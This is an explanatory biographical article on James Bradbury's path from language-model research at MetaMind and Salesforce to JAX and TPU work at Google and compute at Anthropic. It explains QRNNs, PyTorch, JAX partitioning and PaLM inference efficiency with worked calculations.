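# James Bradbury: language research, machine learning software and AI compute

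## Bradbury's career and the records that document it

James Bradbury is head of compute at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, data centres, power and machine time needed to train and run models. Bradbury has a degree in linguistics and began as a researcher on neural networks for language. His work later moved toward the software and machines that run such networks.

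An AI company with too little compute has to settle for smaller models or turn customers away. Anthropic said in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* that it was renting more of Google's chips to serve its more than 300,000 business customers and to do testing and research. In April 2026 it announced a further agreement for multiple gigawatts of capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic was still scrambling for data centre space that August, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). The compute team plans capacity and advises on cloud strategy and on decisions that affect the budget, according to Anthropic's job advertisement *Capacity Engineer, Compute*.

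### Chips, training and frameworks

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud updates Kubernetes Engine with support for trillion-parameter AI models* (2024) compares them to knobs that a developer can adjust. In training, a program makes these adjustments automatically. It runs the model on a batch of data, measures how far its predictions were off, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. In inference, which follows training, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces answers for users.

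A training run is a single huge job in which thousands of chips must work in sync, whereas inference is a stream of small jobs that grows with the number of users. Bradstock and Różacki (2024) wrote in *65,000 nodes and counting* that the most advanced models of the time had close to 2 trillion parameters and that training large models already took clusters of more than 10,000 nodes. A node is one server, usually with several chips.

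Most of the computation in a neural network is the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Accelerators are chips that do this faster than ordinary processors. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. Anthropic buys from all three companies. *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025) describes groups of up to 9,216 seventh-generation TPUs linked so closely that they share memory and act as a single unit. Several papers that Bradbury co-wrote while at Google deal with how to divide a model's calculations among many chips so that few sit idle waiting for the others.

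Researchers write models in a framework, a software library for building and training neural networks, and other programs translate their code into instructions for each chip. *Exploration of TPUs for AI Applications* (2023) lists three frameworks that people use with TPUs: TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. A compiler, XLA, takes the framework's graph of the operations a model needs and turns it into code that the chip can execute. The quality of compilation greatly affects cost. In one comparison in the paper, XLA let eight Nvidia GPUs train the language model BERT about seven times as fast, with about five times as many examples in each batch.

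Bradbury contributed to PyTorch and later to JAX. JAX is still relevant to his current job at Anthropic, which builds its models partly with it (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025, *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*).

### Stanford, MetaMind and Salesforce

The main source for Bradbury's early career is NVIDIA's *James Bradbury*, a biography of a few lines that accompanies an article he wrote for the chip maker's developer site. It describes him as a research scientist at Salesforce Research with a linguistics degree from Stanford University, but does not give the year or level of the degree. According to the undated biography, he joined Salesforce when it acquired the start-up MetaMind in April 2016.

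*Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind* (Kokalitcheva, 2016), an independent news report, confirms the acquisition. It appeared on 4 April 2016, the day the two companies announced the deal. Richard Socher, MetaMind's chief executive, had co-founded the firm in 2014 to sell deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as a tool for business decisions. Its products covered language, images and predictions from databases. MetaMind had raised $8 million, some of it from Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. The companies did not disclose the price. MetaMind's service closed within about two months, and Salesforce planned to build the technology into its own products.

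Bradbury's start date at MetaMind is less certain. His entry in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography, is listed as *James Bradbury 0002* and begins with a 2015 preprint (a paper posted online before or without formal publication) that he wrote with Socher and seven others. If he was already on the staff when it came out, he joined in 2014 or 2015, within about a year of the company's founding.

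Bradbury's years at Salesforce are unusually well documented in papers, partly because Socher, who ran the research group after the acquisition, encouraged his staff to publish. The group put out 20 papers in 17 months, according to McLaughlin in *The Scientist Behind Salesforce’s AI Push*. Bradbury's dblp list has 18 entries, but it counts a preprint and the conference version of the same paper separately. Without the duplicates there are 10 papers, nearly all on language.

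### Google and Anthropic

Bradbury probably moved to Google in 2018 or 2019, but the evidence is indirect. His last new preprints with the Salesforce group date from December 2017. *JAX, M.D*, a paper about a library for simulating physical systems, first appeared in December 2019. It thanks the JAX and XLA teams, and four people in particular, including Bradbury, for feedback and assistance. He was therefore probably on the JAX team at Google by then, although the acknowledgment does not state his employer and may have been revised in a later version. A 2020 paper on training with Google's TPUs also lists a James Bradbury as an author, which supports this estimate.

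Bradbury probably did not found JAX, though he is closely associated with it. Roy Frostig writes on his personal page that he created JAX with a few colleagues in 2017, when Bradbury was still publishing from Salesforce.

Publication dates are a misleading guide to when Bradbury worked at Salesforce. One paper from his work there, written with five co-authors, is about translating structured documents. It appeared at a conference in 2019 and as a preprint in 2020. He had left by the second date, and perhaps by the first. After experiments end, writing, peer review and the release of company data can take time, and an author may change jobs in the meantime. This delay also makes his estimated start date less certain, since even the preprints of December 2017 show only that he had done the work by then.

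Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, an interview released on 28 March 2024, records Bradbury's move from Google to Anthropic. In it, Douglas, then a researcher at Google, describes how he was hired. He had been working as a management consultant and running experiments at night on TPUs that Google made available through a programme for outside researchers. He posted questions online about how to train large models on them. Bradbury, "who at the time was at Google and is now at Anthropic", noticed the questions and wrote to him. Douglas said that Bradbury and their manager hired him as an experiment, to see what would happen if they paired an enthusiastic newcomer with some of the best engineers Bradbury knew. Bradbury was one of the people who taught him during his first two or three months.

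Bradbury was therefore at Anthropic by March 2024. The earliest date depends on when Douglas started. The host introduced Douglas by citing another researcher's remark that he had been in the field for only a year and a half, which would mean he started around September 2022. The months of teaching came after that, so Bradbury was probably still at Google near the end of 2022. He changed employers between then and March 2024. The 2023 Google papers that carry his name cannot narrow this range, because of the same lag.

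Bradstock and Różacki, two product managers at Google, quoted Bradbury as "Head of Compute, Anthropic" in a post on Google's cloud blog on 13 November 2024. Vahdat and Lohmeyer used the same title in a post on 6 November 2025. Neither post gives the date he took up the position, so he may have held it well before November 2024. He was still at Anthropic in August 2026, when Deccan Chronicle reported that Amir Salek, who had run Google's TPU business until 2022, would report to him.

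### What the records can establish

An author list is good evidence that a group of people produced a paper together, but it doesn't reliably show who did which part, especially when the list is long. Bradbury is one of dozens of authors on his largest papers, such as those on Google's PaLM language models. Some papers also state what each author contributed, which is better evidence of who did what than the order of names.

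Software records are more detailed. Projects such as PyTorch and JAX keep a public history of the date and author of every code change, so one can check what a particular person changed and when. But much engineering work never becomes a change under the engineer's own name. For example, *JAX, M.D* thanks Bradbury for advice that may have shaped another team's library without his writing any of its code.

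Company statements, by contrast, give a person's title on a specific date and quote the speaker by name, but they are rarely impartial. Both Google Cloud posts are advertisements for Google's products in which Bradbury appears as a satisfied customer, so it would be a mistake to treat them as technical assessments. SiliconANGLE printed his 2024 comment word for word on the day Google published it, which confirms little beyond the fact that Google released it.

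Patents are the least useful records for dating Bradbury's career. Patent Leaderboard's *James Bradbury* lists 25 February 2025 as the issue date of his most recent Salesforce patent. By then he had been Anthropic's head of compute for at least three months. The rules on who counts as an inventor also differ from the customs of authorship. A 2017 paper on a translation method with "latent tree attention" credits both Bradbury and Socher, but the patent of nearly the same name lists Bradbury as the only inventor.

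### Other people named James Bradbury

The same Patent Leaderboard page credits a single James Bradbury with 21 patents, but eight of them are almost certainly another man's. Those eight, the earliest from 2004, concern tissue paper, towels, pulp and the waste water of paper mills. The other thirteen belong to Salesforce and concern neural networks. The two groups have no co-inventors in common, and the names on the Salesforce patents, including Socher, Stephen Merity and Caiming Xiong, recur throughout Bradbury's papers from those years.

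Bibliographies of research have the same problem. The dblp entry for the Salesforce researcher stops at 2020 and leaves out his work at Google, so it misses most of a decade's work. An index of computer science authors puts the later papers, including those on PyTorch and PaLM, on a page titled *James Bradbury* that it marks as a mixture of people with the same or similar names. That page also lists a 2017 conference paper on a system for musical improvisation, which is probably by a musician and programmer rather than by Anthropic's head of compute. The musician took a doctorate at the University of Huddersfield in 2021 and has a separate page in the index, also titled *James Bradbury*.

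A third page in that index, *James Bradbury*, belongs to a computational biologist with a doctorate from the University of Birmingham. Oxford Martin School's *James Bradbury* is a software consultant who works in Python, the language most people use with PyTorch and JAX, so even a matching profession is weak evidence that two records describe the same person. Matching co-authors and employers are better evidence. For instance, NVIDIA's biography helps link the Salesforce researcher to the 2019 PyTorch paper because it lists PyTorch among the projects that researcher was contributing to.

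## Experiments in neural language processing, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018 Bradbury co-wrote papers on question answering, translation, next-word prediction and the meaning of words in context. He is fifth author of the earliest, the 2015 preprint *Ask Me Anything*. *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, 2016) is the closest to his later work. It redesigned the recurrent network, then the standard tool for text, to run faster by leaving the GPU idle less often. Bradbury is listed first of four authors, though a footnote credits some or all of them with equal contribution.

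### Why a recurrent network leaves a chip idle

A recurrent network processes a text one word or character at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network computes a new state from the current word or character and the previous state. The usual version in 2016 was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add.

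The calculation for the 200th word cannot start until the one for the 199th has finished. A GPU has thousands of parallel arithmetic units, but a single step on a single text does not contain enough arithmetic to occupy them. Engineers therefore process many texts together in a batch. This uses more of the chip, but a 500-word document still takes 500 sequential steps.

### How the quasi-recurrent network works

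Bradbury and colleagues split each layer of their network, the QRNN, into a computationally heavy part and a light part. The heavy part contains all the multiplication by learned weights. It is a convolution, which applies the same weights to a short window of inputs at every position. In most experiments the window held the current input and the one before it. From each window the layer computes a candidate value z, which may enter the memory, and a forget gate f. The QRNN's gates depend only on the input, so the chip can compute them for all positions at once, whereas an LSTM must process positions in order because its gates also depend on the previous hidden state.

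The light part, pooling, combines these values in order:

hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ zₜ

Here h is the memory, t is the time step and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose that one entry of the memory starts at 0, that the candidates for three steps are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6, and that the forget gates are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. Then:

- h₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- h₂ = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.32
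- h₃ = 0.25 × 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.53

The high gate at step 2 preserves most of the old memory, and the low gate at step 3 replaces most of it. These steps still run in sequence, but each takes so little arithmetic per entry that the time is negligible in practice. Some versions add an output gate, which scales the memory before it goes to the next layer.

In this design, the entries of the memory never mix within a layer, and the gates cannot respond to what the memory already holds. Stacking several layers partly makes up for these limits. The authors credit David Balduzzi and Muhammad Ghifary, who had used the same pooling formula in a related design earlier in 2016.

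### Accuracy and measured speed

Bradbury and his co-authors compared QRNNs with LSTMs of about the same size on three tasks. One was to decide whether film reviews on the website IMDb, 231 words long on average, were positive or negative. The QRNN was right 91.4% of the time and the LSTM 90.9%. With batches of 24 reviews on one Nvidia K40 GPU, the QRNN took 150 seconds to go through the training data once, and the LSTM took 480. Two older methods had scored above 92%, so the gain here was more in speed than in accuracy.

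Bradbury and his co-authors tested next-word prediction on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The QRNN scored 79.9 and their own LSTM 82.0. Adding another technique against overfitting, which they did not use in the LSTM, lowered the QRNN's score to 78.3.

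The last task was translating German talks into English character by character. The QRNN scored 19.41 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, and the LSTM scored 16.53. With sentences of about 100 characters and batches of 16, each pass through the training data took 1.0 hour for the QRNN and 4.2 hours for the LSTM. Most of the LSTM's settings were copied from the QRNN, which may have lowered its score. An existing system that worked with whole words had scored 24.0.

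The abstract's claim of "up to 16 times faster" depends heavily on the shape of the data. The authors timed a single QRNN layer against Nvidia's own optimised LSTM code during inference, and training gave similar results:

| Texts per batch | 32 steps long | 128 steps long | 512 steps long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5× | 11.0× | 16.9× |
| 32 | 4.2× | 4.9× | 6.4× |
| 128 | 2.1× | 2.0× | 2.4× |
| 256 | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× |

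With 256 texts in a batch, the LSTM has enough parallel work to keep the chip fairly busy, and the advantage almost disappears. Complete models also gain less than single layers. In the Penn Treebank test, the recurrent layers became so fast that other steps, such as computing word probabilities and updating the weights, took at least as long.

### Transformers and the return of recurrence

In 2017, a few months after the QRNN paper, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent memory. For each position in a text, a mechanism called attention scores the other positions for relevance and takes a weighted average of their contents. In a language model, attention uses only the current and earlier positions. During training the whole text is available, so the chip can do this for every position at once. Transformers largely replaced LSTMs in language modelling, partly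 because they learn more from the same training, according to *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026). QRNNs fell out of use along with LSTMs.

The principle behind the QRNN has since come back. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, cite the QRNN paper first among recurrent designs with a linear update, in which each step multiplies the memory by one quantity and adds another, both computed from the input alone. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) explains that these steps can also run in parallel, because a chip can merge them before the memory's value is available. In the example above, steps 2 and 3 together amount to multiplying by 0.225 and adding 0.44, which turns 0.40 into 0.53 as before. By merging neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on,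 a chip can get through 1,000 steps in closer to ten rounds. According to *Gated QKAN-FWP* (2026), Eric Martin and Chris Cundy used this method in 2018 to run QRNNs and similar networks up to nine times as fast as in sequence.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, that ordinary recurrent networks can solve some problems that networks with linear updates cannot. In their experiments, only the ordinary networks did well at determining whether a chain of links connected two points. Some of the waiting between steps in an LSTM is therefore necessary for its more powerful calculation.

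Current models often combine recurrence with attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with linear recurrent layers. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after 49% fewer training tokens (words or pieces of words). They too cite the QRNN paper first for making recurrence parallel, and they name Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear as other hybrids. The new layers are much more complex than a QRNN's, and some attention remains because a fixed-size memory is poor at copying and recalling exact words.

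### Rare words and the WikiText dataset

Bradbury's group had worked on this copying problem in 2016. An LSTM that has just met an unusual surname must store it in the hidden state for many steps to predict it again. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, with Bradbury third of four authors, gave the network a second way to produce a word, a pointer that scores the 100 most recent words and can copy one of them. The probability of a word w is

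p(w) = g × p_vocab(w) + (1 − g) × p_pointer(w)

where p_vocab is the LSTM's ordinary prediction. The weight g comes from an extra slot beside the 100 words, the sentinel. The more of the pointer's score falls on the sentinel, the more the model relies on ordinary prediction.

The model had 21 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 70.9 on the Penn Treebank. A similar LSTM without the pointer scored 80.6, and the best large LSTM in the comparison scored 73.4 with 66 million parameters. The improvement was greatest on rare words.

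The Penn Treebank was a poor test of rare words, since its standard version has no capital letters and only 10,000 distinct words. Bradbury and his co-authors therefore released WikiText, drawn from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. The larger version, WikiText-103, has 103 million words, over 100 times as many as the Penn Treebank, and a vocabulary of about 268,000. They tested their model only on the smaller WikiText-2, where it had a perplexity of 80.8, compared with 96.3 for the better of two LSTMs (lower is better).

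### Translation and word vectors

Bradbury wrote *MetaMind Neural Machine Translation System for WMT 2016* as first author, with Socher as his only co-author (Bradbury and Socher, 2016). The paper describes their entry in an annual translation contest, for news from English into German. The system was a four-layer LSTM with attention. Because they had only 4.4 million human-translated sentence pairs, they first trained a model to translate German into English and used it to translate 45 million German news sentences. On each pass through the training data, they added a different part of this artificial material to the real pairs.

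Their best single model scored 31.6 BLEU, level with the University of Edinburgh's. A combination of four models scored 32.3, against Edinburgh's 34.2, and came second in the human ranking. Their new design, the Y-LSTM, scored 29.3. It passed information about the source sentence to the half of the model that produced the translation only through attention, which they suggested might help in using translation to build general-purpose sentence representations.

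A year later the group tried a version of that idea in *Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017), on which Bradbury was second of four authors. They trained an LSTM to translate English into German and then kept only the half that processes English. Older word vectors, such as GloVe, give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, but the translation network's output for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. They attached these context vectors, or CoVe, to the GloVe vectors and fed both into models for other tasks.

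The benefit varied by task. Scores rose from 76.0 to 79.5 on a question-answering test, but only from 87.7 to 87.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With another kind of vector added, their models set records on that second task (88.1%) and on grading film reviews on a five-point scale (53.7%). More translation data generally helped. CoVe's successors also reused trained networks but did not train them on translation. *Multilingual Text Representation* (2023) traces the line through ELMo and ULMFiT to GPT, which learned by predicting the next word and so needed no translated text.

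### Producing a whole translation at once

A transformer trains in parallel but normally generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) describes a transformer that produces every word of a translation at once. Bradbury is the second of five authors. The first, Jiatao Gu, then at the University of Hong Kong, did the work as an intern at Salesforce.

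Words chosen independently may not fit together. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a model that picks each word separately may produce "Danke Dank". Bradbury and his coauthors reduced the problem by first predicting a "fertility" for each source word, the number of German words it will account for. These numbers set the length of the translation and guide the choice of word at every position. They also trained the model on the output of an ordinary transformer, which is more consistent than human translations. That change alone added about 5 BLEU points.

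On one Nvidia P100 GPU, the new model translated a single sentence in 39 milliseconds. The ordinary transformer took 607 milliseconds with beam search, which tracks several candidate translations at once, so the new model was 15.6 times as fast. It scored 2.7 to 5.8 BLEU points lower than the transformer with beam search, depending on the languages. The paper's results give a smaller loss of 2 to 5 points, which fits a comparison with the transformer when it simply picks the most likely word at each step. The new model was about ten times as fast as that quicker method.

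The new model saves time by using parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle, not by doing less arithmetic. *Reviser* (2026) calculates that either method needs about 31 billion operations for a text of 128 tokens.

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out that that waste still occurs when large language models write one token at a time. The main current alternative is diffusion, which starts from random tokens or blanks and refines many positions together over several rounds. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that refines blocks of 256 tokens and writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, compared with 204 for the ordinary model it was made from. It scores lower on the mathematics test AIME, 69.1 against 88.3, and ordinary models begin to overtake it in total output at about 32 simultaneous requests. The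 QRNN's advantage faded with large batches for much the same reason.

Language models designed to write in parallel can still work mostly from left to right. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that two diffusion models, free to fill in positions in any order, chose the leftmost open one 73% and 92% of the time. Forcing a random order generally made their accuracy on mathematics problems collapse.

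### Hardware efficiency and Bradbury's later career

There is some support for linking these papers to Bradbury's present job, though the link is easy to make in hindsight. The QRNN and the parallel translator were both attempts to make fuller use of a GPU. Even the 2016 contest paper gives training speeds on four GPUs, and its acknowledgments thank Salesforce staff for keeping MetaMind's compute cluster running during the acquisition.

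The other papers fit this reading badly. CoVe was about accuracy and reuse, and the pointer model trained far more slowly in order to keep its calculations correct. Many groups, including the inventors of the transformer, were looking for parallel alternatives to recurrent networks in 2016 and 2017, and Xiong and Socher also co-wrote both speed papers. The experiments used one to eight GPUs, and none of the papers deals with buying chips, supplying them with power or sharing them among teams. The papers are good evidence that Bradbury was interested in using hardware efficiently, but they give no sign that he was planning a career in compute. The software is more directly linked to his next job. The two 2016 papers that name their framework used Chainer, while the 2017 code for CoVe and parallel translation was in PyTorch, to which he also contributed in these years.

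## Software and large-scale experiments: PyTorch, JAX and PaLM

According to NVIDIA's *Posts by James Bradbury*, Bradbury published the NVIDIA tutorial *Recursive Neural Networks with PyTorch* on 9 April 2017, about three months after PyTorch's first release. The tutorial covers a kind of language model that most frameworks of the time handled badly.

### Networks that change with each sentence

A recursive network combines the words of a sentence according to its grammatical structure, whereas a recurrent network processes them one after another. Given "The church has cracks in the ceiling", a recursive network merges the lists of numbers representing "the" and "ceiling" into one list for the phrase. It then merges that list with the one for "in", then "cracks", then "has", and finally "The church". A sentence with a different structure requires the calculations to be done in a different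 order.

During training, a framework works backwards through a record of these calculations to find how each parameter affected the error. TensorFlow and several other popular frameworks built this record, the computation graph, once, before any data arrived. An ordinary "if" or loop in the programmer's code therefore ran only once, so every sentence followed the same path. PyTorch builds a new graph each time the code runs. Chainer already did this, and Bradbury wrote that he and his Salesforce colleagues used to consider it "our secret sauce".

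Bradbury's example was SPINN, a model that other researchers had introduced in 2016. It keeps a stack of words and phrases for each sentence, and at every step it either adds the next word or merges the top two items. Bradbury's code processes 64 sentence pairs in a batch, collects all the merges due at each step and sends them to the GPU as one job. The original program took 21 minutes to compile and about five days to train. His version trained in about 13 hours on an Nvidia K40 and needed no compilation. He credited the speedup to both the batching and PyTorch's efficiency.

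### Torchtext and the PyTorch paper

The tutorial loads its sentences with torchtext, a companion library that prepares text for PyTorch and groups examples of similar length. Ecosyste.ms' *py-torchtext*, a page of statistics on the code's public history, lists 79 commits (recorded code changes) by the user jekbradbury, who ranks fifth among 156 contributors. Bradbury's contact details in the 2019 PyTorch paper include the same user name, which is good evidence that the commits are his. Torchtext's maintainers have stopped developing it and made their last stable release in April 2024.

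*PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) names Bradbury as one of 21 authors and gives Google as his employer, but does not list each author's contributions. The torchtext history is therefore better evidence of his own work, although torchtext is a smaller piece of software.

The paper explains how PyTorch stays fast while running Python line by line. The CPU queues operations for the GPU and moves on without waiting for them to finish. In one test, the GPU took about three times as long to run the operations as the CPU took to queue them, so the GPU was almost never idle. PyTorch also reuses GPU memory instead of repeatedly requesting more from the driver, and it frees each block as soon as nothing in the program refers to it. On six single-GPU training benchmarks, its speed was within 17% of the fastest framework's.

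### How JAX transforms a function

JAX takes a function that a researcher has written in Python and makes new functions from it. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts y by multiplying w by x. The following code defines its squared error on one example, then builds a function that finds how the error changes with w for every example in a batch:

```python
def loss(w, x, y):
    return (w * x - y) ** 2

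slopes = jax.jit(jax.vmap(jax.grad(loss), in_axes=(None, 0, 0)))
```

JAX first traces the function, which means running it with stand-ins instead of numbers and recording the operations: multiply w by x, subtract y, square the result. From the recorded steps, `grad` derives a function for the slope, 2x(wx − y). If w is 3, x is 2 and y is 5, the model predicts 6, which is 1 too high. The slope is 4, so a slightly smaller w would reduce the error.

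The next transformation, `vmap`, makes a function for one example work on many. The code in brackets keeps w the same but changes x and y for each example. If the batch also contains the examples x = 1, y = 1 and x = 4, y = 10, the three slopes are 4, 4 and 16. Instead of looping over the examples, JAX replaces the small operations with larger ones on whole arrays of numbers, which accelerators handle much better. Finally, `jit` passes the recorded steps to the XLA compiler, which can fuse several of them into one.

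Compilation brings back some of the inflexibility that Bradbury described in his tutorial. Under `jit`, an ordinary Python "if" cannot depend on a number that tracing has replaced with a placeholder. This is awkward for a network like SPINN but matters little for a transformer, which performs the same sequence of operations whatever the words are.

### Who wrote JAX

Papers that use JAX usually cite it as Bradbury, Frostig and colleagues (2018), *JAX*. The names are in alphabetical order, according to the project's citation note (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *jax*), so Bradbury's place at the front does not mean he was the lead author. An early introduction to JAX says that Matt Johnson, Roy Frostig, Dougal Maclaurin and Chris Leary started it as a research project. Frostig, Johnson and Leary described a first version in *Compiling machine learning programs via high-level tracing* (2018).

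The year in the JAX citation refers to the first open-source release, in December 2018 according to the SPLASH conference abstract *JAX* (2020), so it does not show when Bradbury did his work. The list of names has changed under that same year, with 11 in one copy of the citation and 12 in another.

Bradbury was on the JAX team by December 2019, when Wanderman-Milne (2019) presented the project in the talk *JAX* at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The slides, *Accelerated machine-learning research via composable function transformations in Python*, list eight Google user names, including jekbradbury. He may have begun contributing earlier.

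Ecosyste.ms counts 95 commits by Bradbury out of 19,841. Peter Hawkins, the most frequent contributor, has 2,674. But Maclaurin, one of the four founders, has only 87, so commit counts are a poor guide to a person's importance to the project. Bradbury's more specific contributions concern dividing work among many chips.

### Training on 4,096 TPUs

MLPerf is a contest that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine made for that year's round by joining four groups of 1,024 third-generation TPUs. Bradbury is the fourth of the paper's 19 authors.

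The simplest way to use so many chips is data parallelism. Each chip has a copy of the model and works on different examples, and the chips then add up their adjustments to the parameters before the next step. Batches get larger with more chips, and beyond some point the model learns less from each example as the batches grow. ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed 44 passes through its training data with batches of about 4,000 images but 88 passes with batches of about 65,000.

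The contest's translation model, Transformer, was harder to spread out. The team kept its batches at 2,048 examples, too few to give each of the machine's 8,192 processor cores its own, so it added model parallelism, in which up to four neighbouring cores share the calculations for the same examples.

The chips formed a grid of 128 by 32, and the links between the four groups were slower than those inside them. To add up the adjustments, Kumar and colleagues summed them first along the 32-chip side, which had only fast links, so the 128-chip side had to carry only one thirty-second as much data. This communication still took 22% of each training step for ResNet-50 and 27% for the language model BERT.

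The team ran the models in both TensorFlow and JAX on all 4,096 chips:

| Model | Training, TensorFlow | Training, JAX | Start-up, TensorFlow | Start-up, JAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29 s | 28 s | 8.3 min | 2.2 min |
| BERT | 23 s | 24 s | 17.3 min | 3.2 min |
| Transformer | 19 s | 16 s | 14.5 min | 4.9 min |

The training times, which exclude start-up, are close because both frameworks used the same compiler and divided the work in the same ways. Start-up times differ much more. In TensorFlow, a single process prepared the program for the entire machine, which took longer on larger machines. JAX ran a separate copy of the code on each of the servers that controlled the chips, and each copy compiled its own program. A few minutes add up for researchers who restart their programs often, but hardly matter in a run that lasts weeks.

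Google set records, but it entered its results in a category for research and internal systems, whereas the Nvidia machines in the paper's comparison were available to customers. Google's machine also had less than half as many chips as the largest TPU groups that Vahdat and Lohmeyer described in 2025.

Kumar and colleagues do not specify what each author contributed. They describe their paper as the first to study JAX at scale, and that study is the part of the paper closest to Bradbury's work on the JAX team.

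### Partitioning in T5X

Bradbury's role is clearer in T5X, a JAX library for training and running large transformers. *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (Roberts, Chung and colleagues, 2022) lists him fifth of five lead authors, who are ordered by impact. According to its contributions section, he "implemented partitioning in t5x and co-wrote the paper". Adam Roberts founded and led the project, and Anselm Levskaya built the first prototype.

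Partitioning determines which parts of the model and the data go on which chip. A model with 540 billion parameters takes up about 1,080 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. A fourth-generation TPU has about 34 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model requires at least 32 of them, and training needs considerably more memory.

T5X treats the chips as a grid with a model side and a data side. In an 8 by 8 grid, for instance, the chips in each group of eight can split the model's calculations while the eight groups work on different examples. The researcher labels the dimensions of each array in the model, using names such as "batch" or "heads". A separate list assigns each label to one side of the grid, or to neither, in which case every chip gets a full copy. To try another arrangement, the researcher changes the list and leaves most of the model's code alone. XLA then works out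 what data the chips have to send one another.

Google's engineers began T5X in the autumn of 2020 and released it publicly in October 2021. By March 2022 T5X and its companion data library, seqio, had more than 1,000 users inside Google, according to Roberts and colleagues. Those users had launched T5X on TPUs hundreds of thousands of times.

Automatic partitioning is convenient, but the compiler does not always choose the fastest arrangement. In January 2023 Bradbury and four others, signing with their user names, proposed an alternative for JAX called shard_map in *shmap (shard_map) for simple per-device code* (sholto, sharadmv and colleagues, 2023). With shard_map, programmers write the code for each chip and specify when the chips communicate. It was meant to work alongside automatic partitioning, so that a programmer could manually control one part of a model and leave the rest to the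 compiler. The proposal's date suggests that Bradbury was still at Google at the start of 2023.

### Running PaLM for users

Bradbury is one of dozens of authors on the paper for PaLM, a family of Google language models from 2022 whose largest member has 540 billion parameters. Google has since replaced PaLM with Gemini. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes how to run PaLM quickly and cheaply on TPUs. Bradbury is the fifth of its ten authors, and the second is Sholto Douglas, whom he had helped to hire. The team based their first version on T5X, a library whose partitioning Bradbury had written.

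Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all of the user's text in parallel. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. Pope and colleagues compared the two by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the calculations the model itself requires. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most of the work.

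The calculation is short. A transformer needs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. In the largest prefill test, PaLM processed 512 texts of 2,048 tokens on 64 fourth-generation TPUs, each with a peak of 275 trillion operations per second:

- Work required: 2 × 540 billion × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁸ operations
- Peak speed: 64 × 275 trillion = 1.76 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
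- Shortest possible time: about 64 seconds
- Measured time: 85.2 seconds
- MFU: 64 ÷ 85.2 ≈ 76%

Few users would wait 85 seconds for a chatbot to start answering, so the team also tested settings for quick replies:

| Task on 64 chips | Texts per batch | Time | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 2,048 tokens, quick reply | 1 | 0.29 s | 43% |
| Write 64 tokens, quick reply | 64 | 1.82 s | 14% |
| Read 2,048 tokens, low cost | 512 | 85.2 s | 76% |
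| Write 64 tokens, low cost | 512 | 6.0 s | 33% |

Writing at the quick setting takes about 29 milliseconds per token, but each token uses about 2.4 times as much chip time as at the more efficient setting. This is mostly because the chips have to read all the parameters from memory again for every new token. For the quick setting, the team stored each parameter in one byte, which leaves about 8.4 gigabytes per chip. Reading them at 1,200 gigabytes per second takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for 64 texts would take only 4 milliseconds at peak speed. Communication between the chips accounts for part of the remaining time. With a larger batch, each reading serves more texts, much as larger batches had kept the GPU busy in Bradbury's LSTM comparisons.

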